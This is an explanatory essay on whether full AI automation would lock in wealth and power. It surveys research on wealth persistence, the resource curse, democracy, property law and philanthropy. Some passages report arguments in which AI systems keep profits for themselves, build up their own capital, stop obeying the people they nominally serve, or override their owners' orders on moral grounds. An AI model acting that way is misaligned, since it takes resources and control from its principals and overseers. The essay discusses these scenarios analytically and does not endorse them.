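The answer is 20 per cent. After 500 bets with the expected 300 wins, someone who always staked 20 per cent of their money would have about 24,000 times what they started with. Someone who staked 5 per cent would have 80 times, and someone who staked half would have less than a millionth of their original money.

Trammell and Patel use a general version of this result. It applies if everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, and some people invest roughly as Kelly's rule prescribes. Over time, the probability that these Kelly investors together own at least 99 per cent of the world's wealth approaches 1, and the same is true of any other share short of the whole.

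The winners could be a very large group, because any saver with an AI adviser could ask it to follow the rule. Two families that both follow it and hold the same investments keep the same ratio of wealth forever. But if the best investments are open only to the rich, Trammell and Patel expect the world to belong to those who were already richest when the era of capital-driven growth began. They advise everyone else to take unusually large risks as the only hope of catching up, though doing so will probably end in bankruptcy.

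It could also take a very long time. In the example, somebody who staked 15 per cent would typically take about 540 bets to end up with half as much wealth as somebody who staked 20 per cent, or more than five centuries if each bet lasted a year. Differences in saving would matter much sooner.

### How long have families stayed rich?

Economists use an elasticity to measure how strongly wealth persists between generations. If it is 0.5, parents who are 10 per cent richer than others have children who are about 5 per cent richer. An elasticity of 1 would preserve the ratios between families' wealth, as happens under Trammell and Patel's four conditions. Rich families would pull steadily away from the rest only if the elasticity were above 1.

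The estimates are well below that. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, traced families by their rare surnames, using the wealth that 18,869 people left at death. They estimated an elasticity of 0.70 to 0.75 per generation, much higher than most comparisons of parents with children had suggested. Even at that rate, the great-great-grandchildren of somebody a hundred times as rich as average would be only about three and a half times as rich as the average person of their own time.

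In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark found similar persistence in several other countries, but his method may exaggerate it. Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan (2018) showed that averaging everyone with the same surname removes much of the luck that moves individuals up and down. The averages then show how long differences between groups last, which can be much longer than a single family's advantage.

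The longest record comes from Florence. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames in the city's 1427 tax records with people of the same surnames living there in 2011. They found an elasticity of earnings of about 0.04 across the whole period. If one surname's holders earned ten times as much as another's in 1427, its holders in 2011 earned about 10 per cent more on average. The effect was stronger for real wealth, meaning property such as land and buildings.

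That is a small advantage, but six centuries is about twenty generations. With an elasticity of 0.5 per generation, roughly a millionth of the original advantage would remain. For 0.04 to remain, the elasticity would have to average about 0.85. Barone and Mocetti suggest that there was almost no mobility before industrialisation, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may affect a child's prospects directly. A shared surname is only weak evidence of descent, and the 2011 records omit families that died out or left Florence. But the result held when Barone and Mocetti adjusted for the quality of the matches and for which families had survived.

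Disadvantage can also persist across generations. Freschi (2024) studied the descendants of foundlings, abandoned children who started with no family fortune. There was surprising mobility outside the elite, but in 2005 the descendants still had lower incomes than the comparison group.

Full automation would remove one way Florentine families kept their position. *What's your (sur)name?*, a VoxEU column by Barone and Mocetti, reports that people are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths today if those with their surname were concentrated in the same profession in 1427. A family practice would be worth nothing once machines did the work. But talented children from poor families would also lose the chance to earn a fortune. The old elasticities reflect education, contacts and paid work as well as inherited property, so we cannot simply apply them to an economy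 in which only property matters.

The aftermath of the American Civil War shows how much the difference could matter. Emancipation abolished the wealth that slaveholders had held in human beings. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those who had owned more slaves were much poorer than the others by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped more than inherited skills did.

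After full automation, a ruined family could still marry into money, but good connections could no longer get its sons well-paid work. Trammell and Patel argue that someone who squandered a fortune would find it essentially impossible to recover, as would all of their heirs. A family whose fortune was confiscated would find it just as hard, so a redistribution of property might last much longer than it did in the South.

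### Plagues and wars

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that inequality has fallen greatly only through mass-mobilisation warfare, revolution, state collapse or deadly epidemics. In Japan, the richest 1 per cent's share of income fell from 19.9 per cent in 1938 to 6.4 per cent in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing had destroyed much of their wealth.

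The Black Death of 1348 killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages. It also broke up large estates, since many owners died at once and customary law divided their land among several heirs, some of whom sold. In his survey *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* (2021), the economic historian Guido Alfani estimates that the richest tenth's share of total wealth fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in parts of Italy and did not recover until the second half of the seventeenth century.

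A plague could not raise wages after full automation, because nobody would need the missing workers. It might concentrate wealth if the survivors each inherited from several relatives. War could still destroy data centres and factories, and governments could still tax the rich to pay for it. But large owners could spread their property across continents, so bombing would hurt them less than people whose property is all in one place. Scheidel's evidence supports the view that great fortunes have been vulnerable to violence, but at least one of his levellers, plague, depended on the economy's need for labour. If AI made the world more stable, as Trammell and Patel suggest, their condition of no shocks would also be closer to being met.

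### Fortunes that heirs cannot spend

The plague that struck northern Italy in 1630 was also devastating, but unlike the Black Death, it did not reduce inequality. Alfani argues that this was because rich families had learned to protect their estates. Many had adopted the *fideicommissum*, a form of entail that passed property down a fixed line of heirs. Each heir could live on the income but could not sell or divide the property, so a wave of deaths changed who held an estate without breaking it up.

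Most Western countries abolished entails one to two centuries ago, but family trusts can restrict heirs in much the same way. The founder hands the assets to trustees, who manage them under the trust deed and pay the heirs only what it permits. English law traditionally limited how long such restrictions could last. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983, and other American states followed, so a trust there can in principle last forever.

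A trust can impose the persistent saving that compounding requires. In the earlier example, a family's fortune would rise and fall if each generation chose its saving rate at random. A deed requiring trustees to reinvest 90 per cent of the returns would keep the fortune growing at 18 per cent a year, however reckless the heirs were. Trammell and Patel expect families to want such deeds much more once a spendthrift's children can no longer fall back on wages, and they think AI trustees may be easier to bind to a policy than human ones.

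High returns would also make it easier for a fortune to survive division among heirs. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes. The first saves 90 per cent of its returns and divides its fortune among three children, while the second saves 60 per cent and leaves everything to one. With a 5 per cent return, the first family is only 1.5 times as rich as the second after thirty years, so each of its heirs gets about half as much as the second family's heir. With a 20 per cent return, the first family is 4.8 times as rich, and each of its heirs gets more than the second family's heir.

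Inheritance might become less common, though. thezvi objects that if AI produced such an economy, it would probably also have cured ageing, so the owners would not die and there would be nothing to inherit. Fortunes would then no longer pass to heirs, who have historically spent or divided them, but the owners might not stay thrifty themselves. Even if people only lived much longer, the young could be poor while they waited to inherit. Today they can earn a living while their parents are alive, but without wages they would depend on gifts. Meanwhile, a fortune growing at 18 per cent a year would become about 140 times larger between an heir's thirtieth and sixtieth birthdays. Trammell and Patel think parents might respond by handing over much more of their wealth while they were alive.

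Charitable foundations could compound in the same way as family trusts. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which limits their growth when returns are modest. With a return of 20 per cent, a foundation could meet this requirement and still grow by roughly 15 per cent a year, faster than the fortune of a family that earned the same return and spent two-fifths of its income.

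Both kinds of institution depend on the law. France's revolutionaries banned entails in 1792, after some entails had kept estates together for generations. A later legislature could also ban perpetual trusts if it had the power and wanted to.

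## Would people keep political power and property once their work is not needed?

Family trusts and public dividends both depend on who controls the state, because courts must enforce a trust's deed and a government must keep paying a dividend. In a democracy, most voters work for a living or used to. One group of theories holds that workers got the vote because the powerful needed their work, which suggests they could lose the vote once machines do that work.

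### Why the powerful gave way

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy because voters will tax them, and accept it when resisting would cost more. Suppose an elite facing protests has an income of 100 and expects an elected parliament to take 30. If it refuses to hold elections, it has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything in an uprising, which is an expected loss of 40. Crushing the protests would cost 50 in soldiers' pay and production lost to strikes. Holding elections is therefore the cheapest option. Offering the protesters money would be less convincing, because the elite could stop paying once the protests ended.

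Now suppose machines do both the work and the policing. Strikes cost the elite nothing, repression costs 5, and voters without wages want 60 instead of 30. The elite is 55 better off if it refuses.

Ben Garfinkel (2021), a researcher on AI governance, makes this argument about automation in *Is democracy a fad?* He starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why democracy spread along with industry. Landowners had much to fear from voters, who could divide an estate among themselves and keep farming it. Industrialists had less to fear, because a car factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited from tax-funded schools. Refusing reform also became more dangerous as workers moved to cities, where crowds form easily, and as governments came to rely on mass armies.

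Full automation would reverse most of these changes. Employers would gain nothing from an educated public, nobody could strike or resist conscription, and machines could suppress protests. Garfinkel adds that democracy was rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only about two hundred. Trends of that length have often reversed, as ancient Greece's trend towards democracy did. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, he thinks there is roughly an 80% chance that a substantially smaller proportion of people will live in democracies. One reader objected that nobody had counted how often such trends reverse, and suggested odds closer to even until someone did.

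Garfinkel acknowledges that the theory leaves many cases unexplained. India, for example, adopted universal suffrage when most of its people were farmers. An elite that would never have granted the vote might still struggle to take it away from people who had used it for generations, especially if judges, officials and soldiers were loyal to the constitution.

### AI as a kind of oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call the danger *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse" that many economists and political scientists think afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals. They argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay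 more tax. A "rentier state", which relies mainly on income from a resource such as oil, needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port.

If AI produced most of a country's income, taxes on the companies that made and used it could replace taxes on wages. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for tax systems that become more like those of these two countries. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does, because oil runs out and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

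Some rulers with oil wealth provide for their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 the two countries had similar resource income per person, slightly over $8,000, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to rulers trying to defuse credible threats of revolt. AI could weaken this incentive, since automated surveillance and drones could make revolt much less threatening.

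### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the leverage theory, because their governments can collect a large income that few citizens help to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated how well a country's reliance on oil, measured by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10 (most democratic). He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it was an established member of the OECD, and the year.

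Each percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. Fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of GDP in Nigeria and Kuwait, so oil alone would have lowered each country's score by roughly 1.5 points. But oil also raises incomes, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Ross calculated the combined effect for a country of 20 million people that discovered a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if its average income had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

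Exports of metals and ores were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. This fits the leverage theory, because farming needs many workers. However, governments also get less revenue from farm exports, which could also explain the difference, and Ross's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Comparing countries has a more serious problem. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil, and some unmeasured part of its history might explain why it is not a democracy. Researchers can reduce this problem with "fixed effects", which in practice compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

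Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their main criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. They found no evidence of this, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis and argue that it does show a resource curse, but only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep the profits. Before then, much of the money went to foreign companies, so a country could export a lot of oil without making its ruler rich. If they are right, the effect may be hard to see in two centuries of data because it began only about fifty years ago.

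The effect also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. In a later review of the research, summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This claim is narrower than the claim that oil destroys democracies, and the evidence for it is better.

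The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about countries that are already autocratic when AI takes over the work. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press long before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, doubts that countries without such institutions could easily copy it.

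Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, but even Norway is little guide to what happens when a government no longer needs its people. No democracy has yet faced a time when its citizens' work had lost its value. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's share. Norwegians still did nearly all of the country's work and made up its army and police, and most government revenue came from sources other than oil.

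Who receives the income from AI could matter as much as the amount. If Andersen and Ross are right, rulers gained strength from oil once they controlled the profits. A government that owned the leading AI systems would be in a similar position, but one that taxed a few private AI companies might come to depend on them. Voters could lose influence to officials in the first case and to company owners in the second.

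Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to increase social tension in advanced democracies, but thinks faster growth and capable governments may soften the effects. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines the possibility that AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome.

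### Leverage without work

Trammell and Patel think that voters could keep control of the state after full automation. They accept that workers would lose their economic leverage, and they think it is hopeless to try to preserve it by steering technology away from replacing people. But people can also have power because they are able to cause disruption. Trammell and Patel argue that it should be possible to design a system that gives ordinary people enough of this power to demand a say in laws and the use of resources, but not enough to do catastrophic damage. They compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get through work and had to start getting at the gym when work became sedentary. They don't describe what the political equivalent would be.

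They also argue that democracies would find it easier to redistribute. Today, high taxes can discourage people from working hard or starting companies. If machines did the work and founded the companies, taxes would no longer have this effect, although they could still discourage saving. Voters also tend to think income from capital, especially inherited capital, is less deserved than pay, so they might be more willing to tax it.

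Garfinkel draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. If redistribution becomes easier and fortunes have nothing to do with merit, voters will demand more of it, and the rich will have a stronger reason to get rid of elections. The two arguments are compatible, because Trammell and Patel describe what voters could do if democracy survived, while Garfinkel asks whether the rich would let it survive. In the earlier example, voters want to take 60 instead of 30, which helps the poor if they can still vote. But if repression costs only 5, the rich have a reason to stop them voting.

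*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden seizure of power by AI. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function, so replacing people step by step could remove the pressure to serve them. One of the paper's co-authors applies this argument to the state in a comment beneath Trammell and Patel's essay, which is the most direct reply to it. The co-author argues that governments depend on people to do their thinking, staff their security forces, refrain from revolt and vote, and that all of this dependence would fall at roughly the same time as the labour share.

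Suppose a president loses an election and orders officials to ignore the result. Today, clerks can leak the order, judges can rule against it, soldiers can refuse to clear the streets, and crowds can shut down the capital. If AI systems ran the ministries and the police and obeyed the president, none of these obstacles would remain, and nobody could enforce the election result.

The comment also disputes that people's ability to cause disruption would protect them. Much of the damage they could threaten would fall on other people, and a state that ran mostly on machines would have less to fear from that damage. If the threat did work, a large free population would be a danger to the state, giving it a reason to restrict people or to want fewer of them. Predictive policing could also find opponents before they organised.

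These are strong objections to relying on disruption. The claim that the state would stop depending on people in its other ways all at once is less secure, because governments can automate different jobs at different times. A country could let AI process its tax returns and still require human officers to command its troops and human judges to decide its constitutional cases. Such rules would preserve some of the obstacles in the president's way, though a country that feared a faster enemy might abandon them. Voters would also have to pass the rules while they still had the power to do so.

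### Would today's owners keep what they own?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) argues that human owners of capital could lose their position even without war or revolution, and even if people owned everything at the start. People who expect a permanent underclass usually assume instead that these owners would be safe. Beren's model is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power and lost both over the next one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries.

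The aristocrats owned farmland, but factories and railways offered much higher returns and could expand much faster, so industrialists who began with a small loan overtook families with large estates. AI might likewise create assets that hardly anyone owns today. Investors could try to protect themselves by buying a little of everything, but no index fund holds every new company, and many of the new companies that drive growth need little money from outside investors.

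Beren also expects AI systems to know more than human investors about the businesses they run. Suppose a landowner knows that a field is worth 100 a year as farmland, while an industrialist knows that a factory on it would earn 1,000. If the landowner asks for 150, the industrialist pays it and keeps 850. To capture all the gains, the landowner would need to know what the site was worth to each possible tenant and have no competitors. Human owners who supplied money or land to AI-run businesses would be in the landowner's position. If the AI systems could keep what was left after paying the owners, they would build up capital of their own.

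Even small losses could eventually leave human owners with almost none of the world's capital. If they lost 1 per cent of their share in each round of investment, they would hold less than half after 69 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 459. Beren thinks that in past economic revolutions the established owners probably captured less than half of the value. At that rate, human owners' share would fall below 1 per cent within seven rounds. Faster growth would also make the rounds shorter.

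This calculation assumes that nothing flows back. Let *h* be the human share of capital, *a* the fraction of it that passes to AI systems in each round, and *b* the fraction of the AI systems' share that returns to people through taxes, gifts or trade. Then

$$h_{t+1} = (1-a)\,h_t + b\,(1-h_t)$$

and the human share settles at *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is zero, people eventually own almost nothing. If *b* is 5 per cent, they keep 83 per cent. Beren himself expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, and he thinks welfare states might pass a large surplus on to people. Whether human ownership dwindles towards nothing therefore depends on whether people still control the government that sets *b*.

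Whether people keep their wealth also depends on whether AI systems can own anything. Trammell and Patel assume that an AI entrepreneur's profits would go to its owner, while Beren assumes that some AI systems would act for themselves and keep the profits. He says there is little direct economic reason to build independent systems when obedient ones would be just as useful, but he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. The loss of profits to these systems would be a serious danger only if they became common.

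Owners might lose control of their property without losing title to it. Shareholders already know much less than managers about the companies they own, and someone with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI systems managed those companies faster than people could follow, shareholders might keep receiving dividends but have almost no influence over what the companies did. Beren thinks people could irreversibly lose control this way while still owning most of the world on paper.

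He doesn't think this would necessarily make people poor, because a small share of a much larger economy could still buy a great deal. Many descendants of aristocrats live more comfortably than their titled ancestors did, though they no longer run the country.

### Seizure by the state

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the blogger Borretti expects owners to lose their property more abruptly. Once AI systems run the companies, the owners do no useful work, and they have no army. Their wealth consists of legal claims that the state enforces. In a war for survival, a government that wanted their factories could transfer the shares to itself, and AI managers that obeyed the law would keep working for the new owner.

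The usual objection is that countries that respect property become richer than countries that confiscate it. Borretti replies that this is true because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds, whereas an obedient AI system would work just as hard after a confiscation. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier for the same reason, so the change would help a dictator seize the wealth of the rich as well as help a democracy tax it.

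Even if Borretti's reply is right, owners would have some protection. They could respond to the threat of confiscation by spending their wealth or investing it abroad, which would slow growth at home. The American and British governments also directed industry during the Second World War without abolishing private ownership. But they needed the cooperation of managers and workers, and a government with obedient AI systems might not.

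Borretti then argues that the officials who had taken the property would lose power as well. People need sleep and think slowly, so states that left more decisions to AI would have the advantage in a war. Human leaders would eventually approve choices they could not properly assess. This argument depends on continued military rivalry, and on AI systems that no longer serve the people they nominally work for. If the systems remained obedient, leaders who delegated most decisions could still choose the state's aims. Borretti doubts that systems far more intelligent than people would remain obedient, but he supports this mainly with rhetorical questions.

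### Could property law hold?

Retired people already live on property and pensions without working, and younger, stronger people do not usually take everything they have. One reason is that most workers expect to retire and want the same protection. Another is that owners of all kinds benefit from rules that apply to everyone. If a court let one company seize a pensioner's shares because the pensioner was weak, other companies would have to worry that someone stronger could seize their property too. AI systems that traded with one another over long periods could want reliable courts for similar reasons, and might find it easier to keep protecting human owners than to argue about which exceptions to allow.

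*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests including AI systems in this arrangement by giving them many of the rights adults have, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. A system that could earn money lawfully would have less reason to steal it, and one that owned property would have something to lose if the law collapsed. But AI systems could then keep and reinvest their profits, which is the leak that Beren describes. He recommends instead preventing AI systems from becoming able to reproduce, trade and support themselves independently. People might therefore have to choose between granting these rights, which could keep the peace but slowly reduce the human share of wealth, and keeping all ownership for themselves, which some AI systems would have reason to resist.

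History also gives reasons to doubt that general rules would protect everyone. European courts enforced contracts between merchants during the same centuries in which Europeans took land from Native Americans and bought and sold Africans. Excluding those people from the law's protection did not make the merchants' own property less secure. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property but not ours. People might even lose their property legally, by signing contracts they could not understand.

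The case that property law would protect people is strongest if AI systems remain under human control, or if AI systems that own property still need human institutions for their own dealings. It is much weaker if they can build separate institutions that leave people out. This protection would matter to people with little property as well as to the rich, because a citizen's stake in a national fund would also be a legal claim, and a government able to confiscate a billionaire's shares could usually cancel that stake. A democracy that wanted to share the gains would need enough power to tax the largest owners, and courts strong enough to stop a later government from taking everyone's share.

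## Would the owners share anyway, and would a small share be enough?

If voters lost the power to tax the owners of capital, everyone else would depend on what the owners chose to give. Some people think even a small share would be plenty. Suppose world output grows a thousandfold and the owners receive all of it. They could then end poverty by giving away a thousandth of their income, which would equal everything the world produces today, or roughly $14,000 a year for each person now alive.

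The blogger Scott Alexander expects the rich to share enough to keep people without savings as well off as they are now (*Open Thread 415*, 2026). He reasons that this would take 1 per cent of wealth after hundredfold growth, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, and 0.0001 per cent after millionfold growth, on the scale of settling the solar system. He notes that Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government.

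L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, is much gloomier about AI but accepts that a small share of a large enough fortune could provide for everyone. American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1 per cent of it, spent on foreigners, could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At one doubling every three months, that would take four years.

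The argument has three premises. Some owners must care at least slightly about other people. Extra wealth must matter less to them as they get richer, so that giving it away makes little difference to them. And competition with other owners must not force them to spend everything on keeping up.

### Do people give more as they get richer?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, examines the first two premises in an essay written with Fin Moorhouse. They represent an owner's preferences as

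$$U(x, y) = f(x) + y$$

where *x* is what she spends on herself, *y* is what she spends on others, and *f* rises more and more slowly. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 100 ln *x*, with both amounts in millions of dollars a year. When she spends $1 million on herself, she values another dollar of her own spending a hundred times as much as a dollar for strangers. But the value of her own spending keeps falling, and once she spends $100 million the two are equal. With an income of $50 million she gives nothing. With $200 million she gives half, and with $100 billion she gives 99.9 per cent.

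This only works if her selfish desires level off, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some might not. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want bigger monuments than a rival has. If her preferences were 2*x* + *y*, she would give nothing however rich she became. She might also care about an ideology that does nobody else any good. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a larger share of resources to go to altruism in future but see no strong reason to think most resources will. For the small-share argument, a thousandth would be enough.

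They estimate that the world's billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion, give away some $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return, though perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend rather than reinvest. Giving has not kept up with wealth recently. Fortune (2025) reports that gifts by very wealthy Americans stayed at about $85 billion a year while their fortunes grew, so they gave 0.75 per cent of their wealth in 2020 but 0.5 per cent in 2022. Two years of rising asset prices is a short test, because donors may take much longer to decide what to do with a gain. But giving has also lagged behind wealth among the most generous. By the end of 2025, the 25 leading American philanthropists had given away 14 per cent of their combined wealth over their lifetimes, the lowest share since 2021, according to The Business Standard's *America's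 most generous givers*.

Even 0.5 per cent of wealth a year would be several times what the argument requires after thousandfold growth. But giving varies widely around the average. Larry Page has given away 0.03 per cent of his fortune, Elon Musk 0.06 per cent and Warren Buffett nearly 32 per cent, according to Forbes figures in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World's Least Charitable to the Public* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that George Soros has given away 76 per cent. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, not money still held in a foundation.

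Buffett's percentage is about a thousand times Page's. After thousandfold growth, if every owner gave away the same fraction of their income as Page has of his fortune, their gifts would total less than today's output, while at Buffett's fraction they would total more than 300 times today's output. If only a few people owned most of the capital, the living standards of billions could depend on whether those owners gave like Page or like Buffett. A single owner could also give enough to replace today's output if they held a thousandth of the world's capital and gave away all the income from it.

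Trammell and Patel argue that the most persistent savers will end up owning nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these savers could be altruists, who have a reason to save now if that lets them help more people later. But somebody could be just as patient in pursuing their own pleasure or a bad ideology.

How much the poorest would receive also depends on where the gifts go. If the billionaires' $50 billion were divided among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $60 a year. If the giving grew a thousandfold, each would get $60,000. But donors also pay for universities, museums and medical research, and if only a hundredth of the larger sum reached the poorest, each would get $600.

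### How well do the rich keep their promises?

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) follows the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. Thirty-two of these are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 283 per cent, or 166 per cent after inflation. They would have to give another $367 billion to reach half, which implies that they have given about 16 per cent so far.

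Only one living couple from that first group, Laura and John Arnold, has given half. The others can still do so in their wills, so signatories who have died are a fairer test. Of 22 American signatories who have died, 8 gave away at least half, and Chuck Feeney gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive. Some of the other estates are still unsettled.

About 80 per cent of the first group's gifts went to private foundations, which can hold the money for years while the donor's family decides how to use it. The institute wants higher taxes on wealth, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential* describes it as a progressive think tank. The institute's figures still show how weak a public promise can be when nobody enforces it. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the investor Peter Thiel was persuading billionaires to abandon the pledge.

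### Moons, galaxies and benevolence

L Rudolf L's essay, which later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, predicts a permanently static society in which those who held capital at the start keep their advantage. Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) with eight reasons for doubt. Several don't depend on the owners' generosity. For example, AI might kill everyone, or voters might tax the plutocrats, which he thinks is pretty likely. A superintelligence might equalize wealth on its own initiative, but he doubts that companies or governments would build one that put its own moral judgement above their orders. Some rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children, but others wouldn't.

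Alexander also considers what would happen in space. With about 400 billion stars in the galaxy and about 3,000 billionaires, the rich might live on their own worlds, so that ordinary people never met anyone richer than themselves. Or they might rule separate colonies and compete for settlers by offering them better lives. That competition would help the poor only if rulers wanted them as settlers. He acknowledges that a ruler might prefer to populate a world with descendants or with people designed to order, and leave everyone else on Earth.

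In another of his scenarios, a small allowance could make people rich. Everyone receives a basic income of $50,000, and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of it would have $25 million at the start of the second year. The widest gap might then be between people alive early enough to invest at those rates and the generations born after them. This assumes that small savers get the same returns as large ones, which Trammell and Patel doubt.

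In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander argues that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, "you'll be fine". Dario Amodei has pledged 10 per cent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander thinks the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* replies that supposing today's shares will buy galaxies at all shows a lack of imagination.

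L Rudolf L has a different worry, that people with nothing to sell would depend entirely on the owners' benevolence. Adam Smith observed that we don't depend on the butcher's benevolence for our dinner, because the butcher wants our money. Sharing would cost an owner so little that even a stingy one would have little reason to stop, but an owner who wants obedience could still threaten to cut off anyone who criticises him. An owner's values could also change, or his heirs could have different ones.

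### Rivals and scarce goods

Competition could prevent even well-meaning owners from sharing. L Rudolf L fears that states which spend on their people will lose ground to less scrupulous ones, until the spending eventually falls to zero.

A good reply to this is that the gift is small. Suppose two equally rich powers both grow by 20 per cent a year. One gives away a thousandth of its wealth in the first year and the same amount, adjusted for inflation, every year after that. The gift becomes a smaller fraction of the giver's wealth each year, so the giver never falls more than about 0.6 per cent behind its rival. That gap would matter if the slightest lead decided a war, but it is unlikely to decide most contests. A growing population would raise the cost, because the same gift would have to support more people.

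Scarce goods are a harder problem, because an allowance equal to today's average income would buy much less if the rich had bid up the price of land. L Rudolf L allows for this by measuring wealth by what it buys for human needs. If rents rose as fast as fortunes, a tenant whose wealth doubled 16 times in dollars would be no closer to affording a home. Alexander thinks the remaining scarcities would mostly be prestige goods, such as old art and real estate on Earth, and that having fewer of them is not a very harmful kind of inequality. But his investment advice in the same essay predicts that land on Earth will balloon in value, which would affect more than prestige for people who have to rent. Cheap transport, taller buildings or new places to live would help, and owners could give people homes as well as money.

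### A promise made in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a contract before they know whether they will become enormously rich. Each company would commit to donating part of any profit too large to be possible without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The rate would rise in steps, as with income tax, but the steps would depend on the company's profit as a fraction of world output.

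Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0.27 trillion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.41 trillion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit, or about $49 for each of ten billion people. If its profit were half of world output, it would owe around $58 trillion, or $5,800 each. The clause therefore raises a lot of money only if one company takes a large part of the world economy. If twenty companies earned $250 billion each, their combined profit would also be $5 trillion, but they would owe nothing. The gains might not go to AI developers at all. Trammell and Patel note that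 most of the profit from past technologies, such as railways, went to the owners of things those technologies made more valuable.

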